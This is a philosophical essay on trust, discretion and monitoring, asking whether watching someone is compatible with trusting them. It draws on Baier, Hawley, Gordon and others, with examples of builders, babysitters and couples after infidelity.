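# Trusted Agents and Monitors: Whom to Trust to Act, Whom to Trust to Watch

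## Who trusts, who acts and who watches

A trusted agent is a person or body given a task and some freedom in how to do it. A monitor observes the agent's conduct or results, and reports on them or intervenes. The truster, which economists call the principal, is the person or body that depends on the agent. Shareholders who leave a company to its managers and appoint an auditor are trusters, and so are parents who leave a child with a babysitter and phone home during the evening.

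Philosophers began studying trust late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier looked for a general account of which trust relationships are morally sound. She found that psychologists, sociologists and lawyers had worked on trust, while moral philosophers had mostly written about promises and contracts. Many later writers start from her account, including some who reject it.

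A home extension can involve all three parties. A householder who cannot build one himself hires a builder, who works on site for weeks while he is at his own job. She decides what to do if she finds soft ground in the trench, and plaster covers much of her work by the time he gets home. He can also hire a surveyor, who visits at intervals, inspects the foundations before the concrete goes in, and tells him whether the work is sound.

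### Trust and mere reliance

The householder relies on the cement mixer to start and the scaffold boards to hold, but he does not trust them. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will happen, even if one has doubts. If the mixer breaks down, he loses a day, but the mixer has not betrayed him. If the builder takes his deposit and goes off to another job across town, he may also lose only a day, but he will feel betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

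For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on her goodwill towards you, rather than on her habits or her fear of punishment. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She also saw that reliance can continue after trust has gone. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may have to keep buying food there, and they may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners. In much the same way, a householder who expects sound work only because a surveyor is coming relies on his builder without trusting him.

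Goodwill does not fit well as the extra factor. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. People also seem to trust strangers without thinking the strangers care about them, and the householder need not think his builder is fond of him. One could define "goodwill" broadly enough to include a builder's professional conscience. The philosopher Karen Jones once defended a broad reading of this kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she later gave it up, because the word then covers any positive motive.

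Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, explained trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. Suppose you trust a colleague to remind you of a meeting and she does not. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) says the fault is yours because the colleague never had an obligation to remind you, so her silence is no evidence that she is untrustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells another of her examples. You misjudge quantities and always bring too much lunch to work, and I rely on eating your leftovers. If you finish your lunch one day, I have no complaint. Now suppose we enjoy eating together, you have told me what you plan to bring tomorrow, and I have said how much I look forward to it. If you then bring nothing, I can reasonably expect an apology.

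On Hawley's definition, the householder trusts the builder to finish the roof if he thinks she is committed to finishing it and counts on her to keep that commitment. He distrusts her if he thinks she is committed but does not count on her to keep the commitment. Tallant (2022) quotes this definition in *Trusting What Ought to Happen* in order to amend it, and notes that Hawley meant "commitment" broadly. A commitment may be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and it may come with a role. He also repeats one of her arguments against explaining distrust by motives. Hawley imagines an honourable opponent who wrongly believes she has committed crimes and campaigns to have her jailed. The opponent bears her ill will, and she cannot rely on them for help. Yet they are open about what they are doing, and she need not distrust them.

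Hawley's account seems the better fit for people who hire one another. The householder may feel betrayed if the roof leaks but not if the garden gate stays broken, because the builder committed only to a watertight roof. But motives still matter. In *Trust*, a later pair of lectures, Baier (1991) considers someone who does what others trust her to do only because the consequences of being caught letting them down would be too bad for her. Once they learn this, they have reason to stop trusting her, even if they still rely on her. If a householder learned that his builder kept her commitments only while she thought somebody might check, he would probably see the same reason to stop trusting her.

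### Trusting someone with something

The householder trusts the builder with his extension, but he may not trust her with his savings or his children. Baier therefore analysed trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Later writers often put a task in the third place, so that A trusts B to do X. In two-place trust, A simply trusts B, with no thing or task specified.

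Most philosophers treat the three-place relation as basic and explain the two-place relation in terms of it. For Hawley, to trust a person in general is to rely on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without thinking of a particular task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love and friendship. Hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra must be explained as love of her for something in particular. A later article, *Trust within Limits*, takes the middle position that trusting someone within a domain is basic. Baier also had doubts. She admitted that there are people we would not trust with anything, and that we don't get there by going through the possible goods one by one and ruling each out.

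The three-place form is the most useful for assigning roles. The householder cannot usefully ask whether a builder is trustworthy without saying for what, and knowing that he can trust her to build walls tells him little about whether he can trust her to inspect someone else's. The domain version fits the building site best, because he hires her for building as a whole, including I-beams and drains, and could not list every separate act.

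Because the acts cannot be listed, the trusted person needs discretion, the freedom to decide how to do a task without first asking or accounting for each step. Baier sees discretion as part of trust. The truster lets the other person decide how best to look after the thing and is willing to wait before asking for an account. Even a very small errand involves some discretion. One reader objected that a child sent to post a letter at the corner has none. Baier replies, in a footnote to the earlier paper, that the authorities in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. The parent trusts the child to do something sensible if that happens, such as bringing the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge.

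A contract can reduce discretion but not remove it, because it covers only the situations that somebody foresaw. Baier remarks that to list the permissible ways of clearing her drains, she would have to be a competent plumber herself.

An agent can fail by taking more discretion than they were given or by refusing to use the discretion they have. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way even if he meant well, because he took charge of more than the parents gave him. Baier's example of the second failure is a university administrator who meets every budget crisis by cutting all departments equally, to avoid thinking about what each one needs. A builder who builds on soft ground because the drawings say to fails her client in the same way.

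### Motive and competence

Trusting an agent means trusting both her motive and her competence. The householder needs the builder to be willing and able to do the work properly, and she may be one without the other.

Hawley describes three untrustworthy people. The first is a scheming manipulator, who may be highly skilled. The second is very nice and cannot say no, so she takes on too much, then misses deadlines or stays up late doing slapdash work. The third may be just as nice, but he is overconfident and lets people down because he overestimates what he can do. Hawley suspects that many of us are untrustworthy in these well-meaning ways far more often than through deliberate dishonesty. She adds that it is also a vice to be so cautious that you avoid blame by never committing to anything. A builder who promises only to try to finish the roof before winter can't be accused of breaking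 her word, but she isn't much use to her client.

Baier describes a case of pure incompetence. In a therapy exercise, a patient lets herself fall backwards into the arms of another patient, who is supposed to say "Trust me!" and catch her. He means well, but she is too heavy for him, and neither of them realizes this until too late. Baier also imagines the opposite case, in which a plumber who knows drains thoroughly uses his visit to plant explosives under the house to settle a grudge.

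The two kinds of failure may not wrong the truster in the same way. In *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, Hinchman (2017) describes a hiker, Andrew, who finds a leaf he likes and asks his companion Bernice to carry it in her pack. If she misjudges how fragile it is and crushes it against the tent poles, that reflects on her competence, but it is hard to see it as a betrayal. If she quietly leaves the leaf on the ground, sure that he will forget about it, she has betrayed him. In a third case, she packs the leaf safely but thinks Andrew is an idiot for asking. Hinchman is inclined to say that this too may betray Andrew's trust, even though the leaf is unharmed and Andrew never learns what she thought.

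Hawley's account is harder on the incompetent. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley argues that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and that norms of competence as well as sincerity govern taking them on. On this view, the overconfident builder did wrong when she said yes. This seems right, and it is compatible with Hinchman's leaf, since a person can be at fault for making a promise without betraying anyone in trying to keep it.

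Competence also poses a problem for Hawley's definition of trust. Tallant describes Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner and then hears from a friend that the delivery firm is sincere and well-meaning but incompetent. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she still relies on the firm, and she still believes it has a commitment to deliver on time. By Hawley's definition, she trusts the firm. But she plainly does not, because she no longer believes the food will come. Tallant therefore proposes that a truster must believe both that the other party ought to do the thing and that they would do it if called upon. The householder who learns halfway through the job that his builder has never put up a roof is in the same position as Elizabeth.

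The truster can find it very hard to tell the two failures apart. A wall may crack because the builder chose cheap mortar to pocket the difference, because she made an honest mistake with the mix, or because of something no one could have foreseen. Baier saw that discretion makes this worse. Surgeons and plumbers who act incompetently, negligently or maliciously can all give the same excuse, that they used their judgment in good faith and things turned out badly. If the truster accepts it, he will go on trusting them, and they can harm him again.

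### What each party holds

The agent has power over something the truster values. While the job lasts, the builder has the access she needs to improve the house, and the same access lets her ruin it.

The monitor has a different set of powers, which are to look at the work, judge it, report on it and sometimes stop it. A monitor may have only some of these. A camera on the scaffold only captures images, so someone still has to know what a badly tied reinforcing bar looks like. A surveyor hired by the householder for an opinion can judge and report, and a public building inspector may also be able to halt the job. A monitor who can stop work has some power over the house itself, because wrongly halting work on the roof can let in the rain.

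The two roles also fail differently. A builder who fails leaves a bad wall, while a surveyor who misses a fault leaves the wall unchanged and the householder more confident in what he already believed. A careless surveyor who checks a good builder's work does no visible harm and may keep a fine reputation for years. False alarms are the exception, since they waste money and goodwill even when the work is sound.

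Motive and competence matter as much for the monitor as for the agent, but the monitor needs a different kind of competence. The surveyor must be able to recognise good brickwork, though not to lay bricks, and must be willing to tell the householder unwelcome news. A role is warranted for someone when the truster has good reason to give it to them. Because the two roles require different things, a good reason to make someone the builder may not be a reason to make them the surveyor.

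One party can fill two of the roles, as when the truster also does the watching. Baier describes a client who stands over his builder and queries every move she makes. The builder may well walk off the job, and Baier asks why, if he knows so much about building, he did not hire unskilled workers and give them orders. Baier does not object to all checking. It is sensible to arrange a phone call during the evening with an untried babysitter, though a surprise visit would offend. A client who watches in person may also lack the knowledge to judge the work he sees.

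Colleagues can watch each other. Two bricklayers on the same wall can see each other's work, so each is both agent and monitor. They understand bricklaying far better than the householder does, but they may also be friends. An agent can also report on herself, as when a builder photographs the foundations before she covers them. A surveyor who specifies how to fix a fault, as well as reporting it, has started to act as an agent and will be inspecting their own decisions on the next visit.

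Writers disagree about whether the roles exclude each other. On one view, the householder who sends in a surveyor has, to that extent, stopped trusting his builder. Baier thought it normal to trust a person on some matters and check carefully on others, and observed that business dealings often go wrong because the two sides have different ideas about which matters are which. Writers also disagree about whether the householder must trust the surveyor, or whether fees and penalties can make that unnecessary. Baier remarked that even people who rely on coercion have to trust the overseer with the whip to do his part. The householder's ignorance is a problem for every view. He may be unable to tell good building from bad even after living in the house for years, which leaves him little to go on in choosing the builder and not much more in choosing the surveyor.

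## The view that to trust someone is not to watch them

*Is it rational to trust?* (2013), by the philosophers Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend, is about the apparent tension between trusting people and being rational. It describes two parents who leave their child with a babysitter and watch her over a video feed the whole time they are out. A rational parent would seem to want as much evidence about a babysitter as possible, and the video feed provides plenty. But watching her constantly suggests that the parents don't trust her, even if they say they do.

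The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case. You trust someone to drive straight home after work, but then you secretly follow them the whole way to make sure they do. By then you seem to have stopped trusting them. One explanation of both cases is that trusting someone with a task partly consists in not watching them do it.

### Discretion and the delayed account

The best materials for this explanation are in Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, which first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but not expected ill will. Once the trusted person also has discretion, the truster is open to harm he has not noticed yet. Unlike a thief who breaks a window to get in, a builder who skimps on the foundations can stay friendly and go on skimping for weeks without the client noticing.

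In her later lectures, Baier says that asking for an account too early is one way trust can go wrong, since the truster has agreed to wait for it. She calls trust an alternative to vigilance, and imagines a wife who counts on her husband to be faithful because he knows she has reliable spies, not because she trusts him.

A householder who trusts the builder with the foundations lets her decide how to lay them, and accepts that for a while she might be doing it badly without his knowledge. If he stations a surveyor beside the trench all day, he hears about bad work at once and gets an account every evening. He still needs her to build the house, but on Baier's view his dependence on her is no longer trust, because he is no longer open to harm he wouldn't notice and no longer has to wait for an account.

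The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces its car case with a line from Baier's earlier paper: "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots". Baier uses the line differently in the paper, just after proposing a moral test, that each party should be able to learn what the other is relying on without this spoiling the relationship. A husband who relies on his wife's fear of him fails the test, because once she sees this she will look for ways to make herself less vulnerable. A wife who relies on covering up her breaches of trust also fails. People who rely on each other's love or professional pride will usually pass.

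The roots are these grounds for relying on someone, and inspecting them means finding out what they are, which is slow and may be painful. Baier feared that this inspection could kill even a healthy relationship, so she suggested keeping it for cases where some distrust already exists. She admitted that leaving trust uninspected was a very risky bet, since it assumes that the arrangements people live under are just. But inspecting the grounds for trust is different from watching what someone does. A householder could watch his builder lay every brick without asking why the builder is loyal, or ask why without ever visiting the site. The passage is therefore decent evidence that Baier thought examining trust could damage it, but rather poor evidence that she thought the same about watching what people do.

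### Exposure, control and the unquestioning mind

Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons, and the differences matter in harder cases. Some start from the truster's exposure to risk. In *Trust as a Commodity*, the economist Dasgupta complained that economists usually take trust for granted although all transactions depend on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he thought trust was relevant when people must act before they can monitor what others do. The householder who pays a deposit in March for a trench that the builder will dig in April needs trust in March because he can't inspect the work yet. This gives him no reason to avoid inspecting it in April, although some readers also credit Dasgupta with the further view that trust ends once monitoring passes a certain threshold.

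The political scientist Russell Hardin held that part of trusting someone is running the risk that they will abuse the freedom you have given them, and he believed that virtually everyone who writes on trust agrees. If you watch closely enough to prevent the abuse, you no longer run that risk. On his theory, a trustworthy person acts from self-interest. She takes the truster's interests into her own because she wants to keep the relationship going, so the argument doesn't depend on goodwill. A householder trusts a builder only if the builder is free to do bad work, even if she does good work purely to be hired again.

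A related argument concerns what philosophers call therapeutic trust, which people extend to make someone more trustworthy. Parents might lend the family car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that their taking the risk will make him more responsible. If he sees his mother following him in another car, he learns that she did not really take the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether therapeutic trust is trust at all, since the parents may not expect him to behave.

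*Trust and control*, a 2000 paper by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, accepts that control and trust exclude each other, but only for a narrow kind of trust, confidence in the other person's own willingness and competence. Other writers cite the paper for the opposition between trust and control. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that the overall trust someone needs before relying on another can include controls and guarantees. For example, a householder may have too little confidence in his builder to hire her on her word, but enough confidence in the builder and surveyor together to sign the contract. They also argue that control can sometimes increase even the narrow kind of trust, by making the other person more willing or more effective. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology, applies the opposition between trust and supervision to artificial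 agents, describing trust in them as delegating a task with little or no supervision.

Most reasons simply count for or against doing something, but some are reasons to leave other considerations out. Orders are the standard example. A soldier who weighs an order against his own opinion of the plan, and obeys because the two happen to agree, has not treated it as an order. Arnon Keren argues that reasons to trust work in much the same way. If the householder has good reason to trust his builder, that reason counts against taking precautions such as watching her closely, and against weighing up the evidence that she is trustworthy. If he goes over the evidence every morning and concludes each time that she will probably do the job, he is predicting her behaviour rather than trusting her.

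Keren uses this idea to defend the view that trusting someone involves a belief about them. That view faces a difficulty, because beliefs ought to follow the evidence and trust often resists it. People stand by a friend despite signs that she is guilty, and trusting her can seem to require this. Paul Faulkner sharpens the objection by suggesting that if you believe someone will do a thing only when you have evidence that they will, you don't really trust them to do it. Keren can reply that the truster does have a belief, together with a reason not to keep reopening it. This seems to me the best account of why the parents' video feed looks so bad, but it has a drawback, since someone who trusts a guilty friend will be among the last to find out.

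C. Thi Nguyen goes further than Keren. He holds that to trust something is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind, and so to stop monitoring, checking and questioning it. His example is a climber who trusts her rope and climbs without thinking about whether it will hold. People have to trust in this way because their minds are limited and they cannot keep checking everything they depend on. Nguyen's account does not require goodwill or commitment, so it allows trust in objects. On this account, the householder trusts his scaffold boards if he walks across them without thinking about their reliability.

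Nguyen's account of trust rules out questioning what you rely on while you are relying on it, but seems to allow questioning before and after. Parents who keep glancing at a video feed don't trust the babysitter in this sense, because each time they are asking whether she is doing her job. A climber can inspect her rope before she leaves the ground and still trust it, as long as she doesn't question it on the way up.

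These reasons don't always apply together. If the parents have no camera but spend dinner going over the babysitter's references and wondering whether they missed something, they are fully exposed to the risk, so they meet Hardin's condition but not Keren's or Nguyen's. If they have the camera but are an hour's drive from home, they would see an accident but be unable to prevent it. They still run much of the risk Hardin had in mind, although Nguyen would deny that they trust her while they watch.

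On all of these accounts, not watching someone isn't enough for trust. Baier describes a wife who never checks on her husband and refuses to listen to unwelcome messengers, but who does not trust him out of her sight. She pretends to trust him, perhaps even to herself.

### The strong and the moderate thesis

The claim that monitoring and trusting are in tension can mean two things. According to the strong tension thesis, monitoring someone on a task is itself a way of not trusting them with that task at that time, as drinking wine is a way of not abstaining. The thesis is not that monitoring causes trust to end. According to the moderate tension thesis, monitoring erodes actual and possible trust relationships over time, which allows a person to monitor and trust at once. On a sensible reading, both theses concern watching someone in order to reduce a risk. A householder whose office happens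 to overlook the site may see the builder all day without monitoring in this sense.

Nguyen holds the strong thesis, because not checking is part of what he means by trust. Judging by the babysitter case, Wanderer and Townsend hold it too. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept a version of it for their narrow kind of trust, except where control increases trust. Dasgupta accepts a limited version if his readers are right about the threshold. Hardin's remarks about exposure and the argument about therapeutic trust commit their authors only to the moderate thesis. Faulkner makes a weaker claim that almost anyone could accept, which is that too much reflection on a trust relationship, perhaps together with efforts to reduce the risk, *can* undermine it. Keren is harder to place, because people do not always act on the reasons they have. A householder could presumably trust his builder and still look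 in on her out of habit, even though his trust gave him a reason not to.

Baier thinks someone can sensibly go on trusting a person while watching them more closely, though she often appears among the supporters of the strong thesis because of her line about the fragile plant. A few pages before that line, she describes a husband who has begun to suspect that his wife's aims for their children conflict with his. He thinks she still has some goodwill towards him and would lose too much if he caught her working against him. Baier writes that he will sensibly go on trusting her "while increasing his vigilance". His trust would become mere reliance on threats if he came to think that only fear kept her in line, but the extra vigilance alone does not have this effect. Baier even argues that he must be trusting his wife to some degree as long as he leaves her any discretion, because he cannot oversee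 everything she does with it.

As a description of how people trust, Baier's example directly contradicts the strong thesis. She did not defend the marriage, which may well be morally rotten by her own test. A defender of the thesis could reply that the husband trusts his wife only with whatever he is not watching, and that reply needs its own section.

Either thesis could also be true without the other. If only the strong thesis is true, a householder who checks the trench on Monday isn't trusting his builder with it that day, but he might trust her on Tuesday as much as he did before. If only the moderate thesis is true, he can trust her while he checks, but each visit leaves him trusting her a little less. Cases like the video feed are evidence about the evening itself, not about how the parents will feel about the babysitter next month. Some watching also seems to help some people, such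 as couples recovering from an affair.

### Trusting on some matters and checking on others

In her lectures, Baier considers a cynic who thinks that only fools trust, and that locks and checks are always sensible or at worst a slight waste of time. Baier resists the conclusion, but concedes that it would usually be foolish to trust someone on some matters without checking on others. Parents can leave the bedtime story to a new babysitter and still arrange to phone at nine. A client who stands over his builder goes wrong because he checks everything.

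The same holds for officials. Baier argues that people still need to trust university presidents and deans, even though these officials can lose their posts for bad performance. She says that audits will be infrequent, because constant checking would be impractical or undesirable, and that between audits everyone else has no choice but to trust them.

Defenders of the strong thesis therefore have a natural reply, which is that the thesis was always about a particular task. If the parents check on one thing and trust the babysitter with another, they never monitor and trust on the same matter, so Baier's examples don't contradict the thesis. Similarly, a householder whose surveyor inspects the foundations but never climbs to the roof still trusts the builder with the roof. This is surely the right description of many arrangements, and it fits the three-place form of trust well.

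It works less well for the phone call. The parents have entrusted the babysitter with their child's safety, and at nine o'clock they ask whether the child is safe, which looks like the same matter. The defender could divide it by time and say that the parents trust her from seven until nine, stop for two minutes, and start again when they hang up, but nobody would describe the evening that way. He could also divide it by content and say that they trust her to look after the child but not to be coping at nine. But if "matter" simply means whatever the truster is not checking at the moment, the claim that nobody can monitor and trust on the same matter is true only by definition.

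The thesis is substantial only if we can tell matters apart without first asking who is checking what. The obvious way is to treat each task that one person hands over to another as a single matter, but then the thesis runs into trouble. Laying the foundations is one task, and the surveyor checks only some of it. The surveyor sees the trench on Tuesday, but the builder decides on Monday what to do about a soft patch, on Wednesday how long to let the concrete set, and all week whether to mention that the delivery was short. The householder depends on her for whatever the surveyor doesn't check. If he would feel betrayed on learning that she had filled the soft patch with rubble after the surveyor left, it is hard to deny that he was trusting her with the foundations, at least in part.

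Treating each matter separately therefore saves the strong thesis only by narrowing it to the claim that a person cannot trust someone to do a particular act while watching that act to make sure it is done. The video feed comes close to such a case because it runs the whole evening and covers nearly everything the babysitter was asked to do. Most monitoring covers much less, so a person can trust someone with some parts of a task while monitoring others.

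### How much checking is too much

If some checking is compatible with trust and constant checking is not, there should be a threshold between them. Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that past a certain point "perhaps" the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that negligible monitoring does not damage trust and says it is difficult to specify how much would be too much. Neither gives a figure, and it may be a mistake to look for one.

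The number of checks seems to be the wrong measure. Baier's agreed phone call and her offensive surprise visit are each a single check. A babysitter might find three agreed calls in an evening tiresome, but could still resent them less than one parent creeping up to the window. The surprise visit is also more informative, since a babysitter who knows that the phone will ring at nine can have everything in order by then. So the parents who phone are accepting worse information than they could have had, which looks like a small act of trust within the check itself.

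The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a different line, between reducing the chance that someone will betray your trust and reducing the damage if they do. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust him, but if they follow him they are trying to prevent the betrayal itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly distinguish control that aims to prevent violations and mistakes from control that aims to prevent harm after they occur. This explains the insurance, and it would let the householder take out a guarantee on the roof without giving up trust. But it does not explain the phone call. If the babysitter behaves a little better because she knows the parents will ring, the call reduces the chance of a lapse, yet it still seems compatible with trusting her.

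The purpose of a check also matters. Baier thinks it unhealthy for people to be so afraid of insulting each other that they won't check even where honest miscounts are easy to make and can be spotted without offence. A shopkeeper who counts the change twice need not suspect anyone of theft. Parents ring a new babysitter largely for a similar reason, since she may mean well but not know what to do if a child has a temperature. The call expresses some doubt about her competence but very little about her motives, whereas a hidden camera is hard to explain as mainly a check on competence.

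I think checking becomes too much when it takes back the discretion that the task was supposed to include, as when a client queries every move his builder makes. It also becomes too much when the truster demands an account earlier than both sides had reason to expect, as when parents watch their babysitter through a secret camera. The babysitter still decides everything for herself, but she reasonably believes that nobody will ask about the evening until the parents come home, when in fact they are getting an account of it minute by minute. If they had told her about the camera and she had agreed to it, they would not be going behind her back, though they might still be trusting her less than parents who only phone.

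This leaves much open, because people often have no clear understanding of when an account is due. In Baier's hardest example, one ally undertakes to defend another from missile attack, and the other undertakes not to retaliate. Each may want evidence that the other is managing to keep its side *now*, and Baier asks whether "now" means today or this minute. She offers no rule, and doubts that there are useful rules for deciding when to trust. A householder with a new builder has a milder version of the same problem. He can reasonably ask to see the trench before the concrete goes in, since nobody can see it afterwards. If he asks again an hour later, the builder may start to wonder whether he trusts her.

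## The view that watching can build and restore trust

The philosopher Emma Gordon argued in a 2022 article that for some people whose trust has broken down, checking on the other person is how trust comes back. Her main evidence is what therapists advise couples to do after an affair. She mainly argues against the moderate tension thesis, that monitoring erodes trust. She also thinks her cases raise problems for the strong thesis, that you cannot trust someone with a task while monitoring them on it.

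### Watching by accident

Gordon begins with watching that you can't avoid. Suppose you trust your very reliable brother to build you a cot, and halfway through, a sprained ankle leaves you on the sofa in the same room, where you can't help seeing him work. Gordon thinks the watching plausibly erodes your trust if you grow suspicious and watch him with that suspicion, but doesn't affect it if you have no suspicions and simply see him at work.

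The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. For example, a demon might be ready to make you give money to a homeless person if you don't choose to. If you do choose to, the demon never steps in, and you may deserve praise even though you would have given the money either way. Similarly, you would have seen your brother at work whatever you thought of him, so watching him is, by itself, little evidence of whether you trust him. Gordon admits that the analogy isn't perfect.

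She therefore revises the moderate thesis to cover only monitoring that expresses the truster's intention to reduce risk. Defenders of the thesis lose little by accepting this, since few of them would have counted the view from the sofa as monitoring anyway. But the revision makes Gordon's argument harder, because she now needs cases in which someone monitors to reduce the risk of betrayal and trust grows as a result.

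### After an affair

Sam and Alice have been a monogamous couple for ten years. Sam accidentally sends Alice a message arranging to spend the night with someone else. He admits that he has been seeing a colleague for several months. Alice agrees to give the relationship a chance if he ends the affair and limits contact with the colleague to work.

Sam can promise that the affair is over, but the affair has made his promises poor evidence. Alice needs evidence that doesn't rest on his word, and monitoring can provide it. The therapists Gordon cites agree. The psychologist Shirley Glass held that after a deception the betrayed partner can trust only concrete evidence that the affair has ended. The unfaithful partner might let her look through his phone and computer, or check in by video from wherever he is. In one of Glass's cases, a man kept his receipts and hotel bills, and invited his partner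 to sit beside him with a book while he used the computer.

The family therapist Katherine Hertlein and her colleagues describe telling couples that it is normal to want to look for evidence, because people rebuild trust by finding each other predictable. If the unfaithful partner resents the checks, the therapist helps him see what his partner is going through, but also treats his dislike of surveillance as normal. The psychologist Douglas Snyder and his colleagues suggest that the betrayed partner's worries may come less often, or pass more easily, after she looks for information. They also encourage couples to take small risks gradually and put up with some discomfort at first.

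In the same literature, the surveillance is meant to be temporary. Hertlein and her colleagues tell therapists to set a time limit, and in their own cases they encouraged couples to discuss how long they could tolerate it. They warn that surveillance can put a couple "back at square one". Glass called gradually reducing the surveillance "lengthening the string". Warach and Josephs warn that without this gradual reduction, the betrayed partner may become obsessed with the details of the affair and question the other relentlessly.

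This is good evidence that therapists use monitoring and think it helps, but weaker evidence that couples need it. As Gordon reports it, the evidence consists of clinical recommendations and case studies, which don't compare couples who monitored with couples who didn't. Couples in therapy are also doing many other things. A study by Abrahamson and colleagues, which Gordon cites, lists forgiveness, changes in how the couple behave together, and outside support among the things that matter. Gordon grants that monitoring is very unlikely to be enough on its own, but she calls it plausibly indispensable. She didn't need that stronger claim, because the revised thesis is that monitoring to reduce risk always erodes trust. A single couple whom monitoring helped would refute that thesis, even if every other couple recovered without monitoring.

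Gordon also accepts that monitoring can still spoil trust in other cases, and her argument doesn't imply that happy couples should read each other's messages. Even for Sam and Alice, it matters how she gets her evidence. In the therapists' examples, the unfaithful partner provides much of the evidence himself, by handing over his phone and keeping receipts. If Alice secretly copied Sam's messages, she might learn more, but he would have shown her no openness, and he would probably be furious when he found out. The therapists' advice mainly supports monitoring that both partners have agreed to.

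### People who have done nothing wrong

Gordon thinks monitoring can also help when neither person in a relationship has betrayed the other. Margot and Aiguo have been dating for a couple of months. He finds her frank and consistent, and he trusts her easily. She can't trust him as easily, because her last partner disappeared with a large sum of her money after calling it a loan, and the one before broke off their engagement without explanation. Gordon suggests that they might benefit from some of the arrangements that help Sam and Alice, perhaps for less time.

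This case is less convincing. Gordon cites no studies of couples like these, and Aiguo would be accounting for what other men did. Margot also may not lack evidence about Aiguo, who has given her no reason to doubt him. If good evidence doesn't reassure her, a month of his bank statements may not either. But if she can learn from them and he doesn't mind showing them, it is hard to see what trust this would erode.

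The third case, which Gordon gives only a footnote, may be the most persuasive. Francesca has just joined the CIA after interviews, vetting and a psychological evaluation. Lives could be lost if she does her job badly, so an experienced officer shadows her at first, and stops once she has shown that she is alert, competent and responsible. Gordon argues that people need more evidence to trust someone when the stakes are high, and that an impeccable CV doesn't provide enough. If every recruit starts this way, Francesca has no reason to take it personally. The shadowing also concerns her competence at least as much as her loyalty, which makes it easier to accept.

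### Whether trust waits until the watching stops

A defender of the moderate thesis could limit it to trusting someone with a particular task, rather than trusting a person in general. Gordon replies with the same couple. The day after Alice learns of the affair, Sam tells her that he will come straight home from work. He tells her this again after two months of agreed monitoring. Alice is more likely to trust him to do so the second time, even if the couple have done nothing else to repair things. Earlier monitoring can therefore help her trust him later, whether or not monitoring him at that later time would undermine her trust.

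The strong thesis is harder to refute, because its defender can accept everything the therapists report. On this account, the affair destroys Alice's trust, she monitors Sam, she gradually stops, and then her trust returns. Monitoring helps restore her trust, but she never trusts and monitors him at the same time. Francesca's case fits this pattern even better, since the agency seems to start trusting her when it takes the shadow away.

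Gordon thinks another version of the story is at least as plausible. In it, the affair badly damages Alice's trust but doesn't destroy it, and she checks on Sam instead of leaving him partly because some trust remains. While she checks, she still trusts him to some degree to come straight home. Her trust then grows as she checks less often.

The defender can answer that Alice may stay because she loves Sam or hopes he will change. She may also trust him with the children and the mortgage but not yet trust him to come straight home. Gordon's argument requires Alice to keep some trust in Sam on the matter she is checking, and Gordon offers little support for this beyond the story itself. Still, if trust comes in degrees, Gordon's account is more natural. When Alice goes from phoning Sam's office every day to phoning once a week, she seems to trust him more, and it would be odd to insist that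 she has no trust in him until she stops phoning.

Gordon must then explain why Alice can trust while monitoring when the parents who watch their babysitter all evening over a video feed apparently cannot. She suggests that all of them want to reduce a risk, but only Alice also wants to restore trust. But suppose the parents are hoping to see enough good evenings to feel able to stop watching in future. Their aim is then much like Alice's, and they still don't seem to trust the babysitter tonight. A better explanation may be that Sam knows about the checks, has agreed to them and can expect them to end.

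### Which risks a truster can ignore

In *Therapeutic trust* (2022), J. Adam Carter focuses on what a precaution protects against rather than on the truster's aims. He argues that parents who insure the car they lend to a teenager can still be trusting him. The insurance reduces the harm a betrayal would do without making a betrayal less likely.

Arnon Keren, who holds that a truster declines to take precautions, would also object to the insurance. Carter replies that Keren's view may be right about taking someone's word. If a friend tells you that the bridge is closed and you go and look, you are no longer taking her word. But buying insurance doesn't replace the teenager's driving the way looking at the bridge replaces the friend's testimony.

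Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, makes a related distinction between the risk that someone lets you down and the risk that the thing you wanted doesn't get done. Suppose a friend agrees to water your plants while you hike the Appalachian Trail. If you hear by phone that he has forgotten and gone abroad, you can send somebody else. The plants will live, but your friend has still let you down. Likewise, Alice can read all of Sam's messages and still be hurt by what she finds. This weakens the argument that monitoring rules out trust by removing the truster's exposure, because some monitoring leaves people fully exposed to being let down and only lets them find out sooner.

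Carter's book *A Telic Theory of Trust* gives a more general account of the risks that a truster can ignore. He treats trusting as an attempt at something, like an archer's shot. The attempt succeeds if the other person does what you entrusted to them, and it is good trusting if it succeeds through your skill rather than by luck. His earlier paper, *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, gives an example of such luck. A police inspector sensibly relies on a museum curator, who has always been trustworthy, to help him catch an art thief. The thief turns out to be the curator's lover, and the curator tosses a coin to decide whether to betray the inspector. The coin favours the inspector, so he is saved by luck and not by his good judgment of people.

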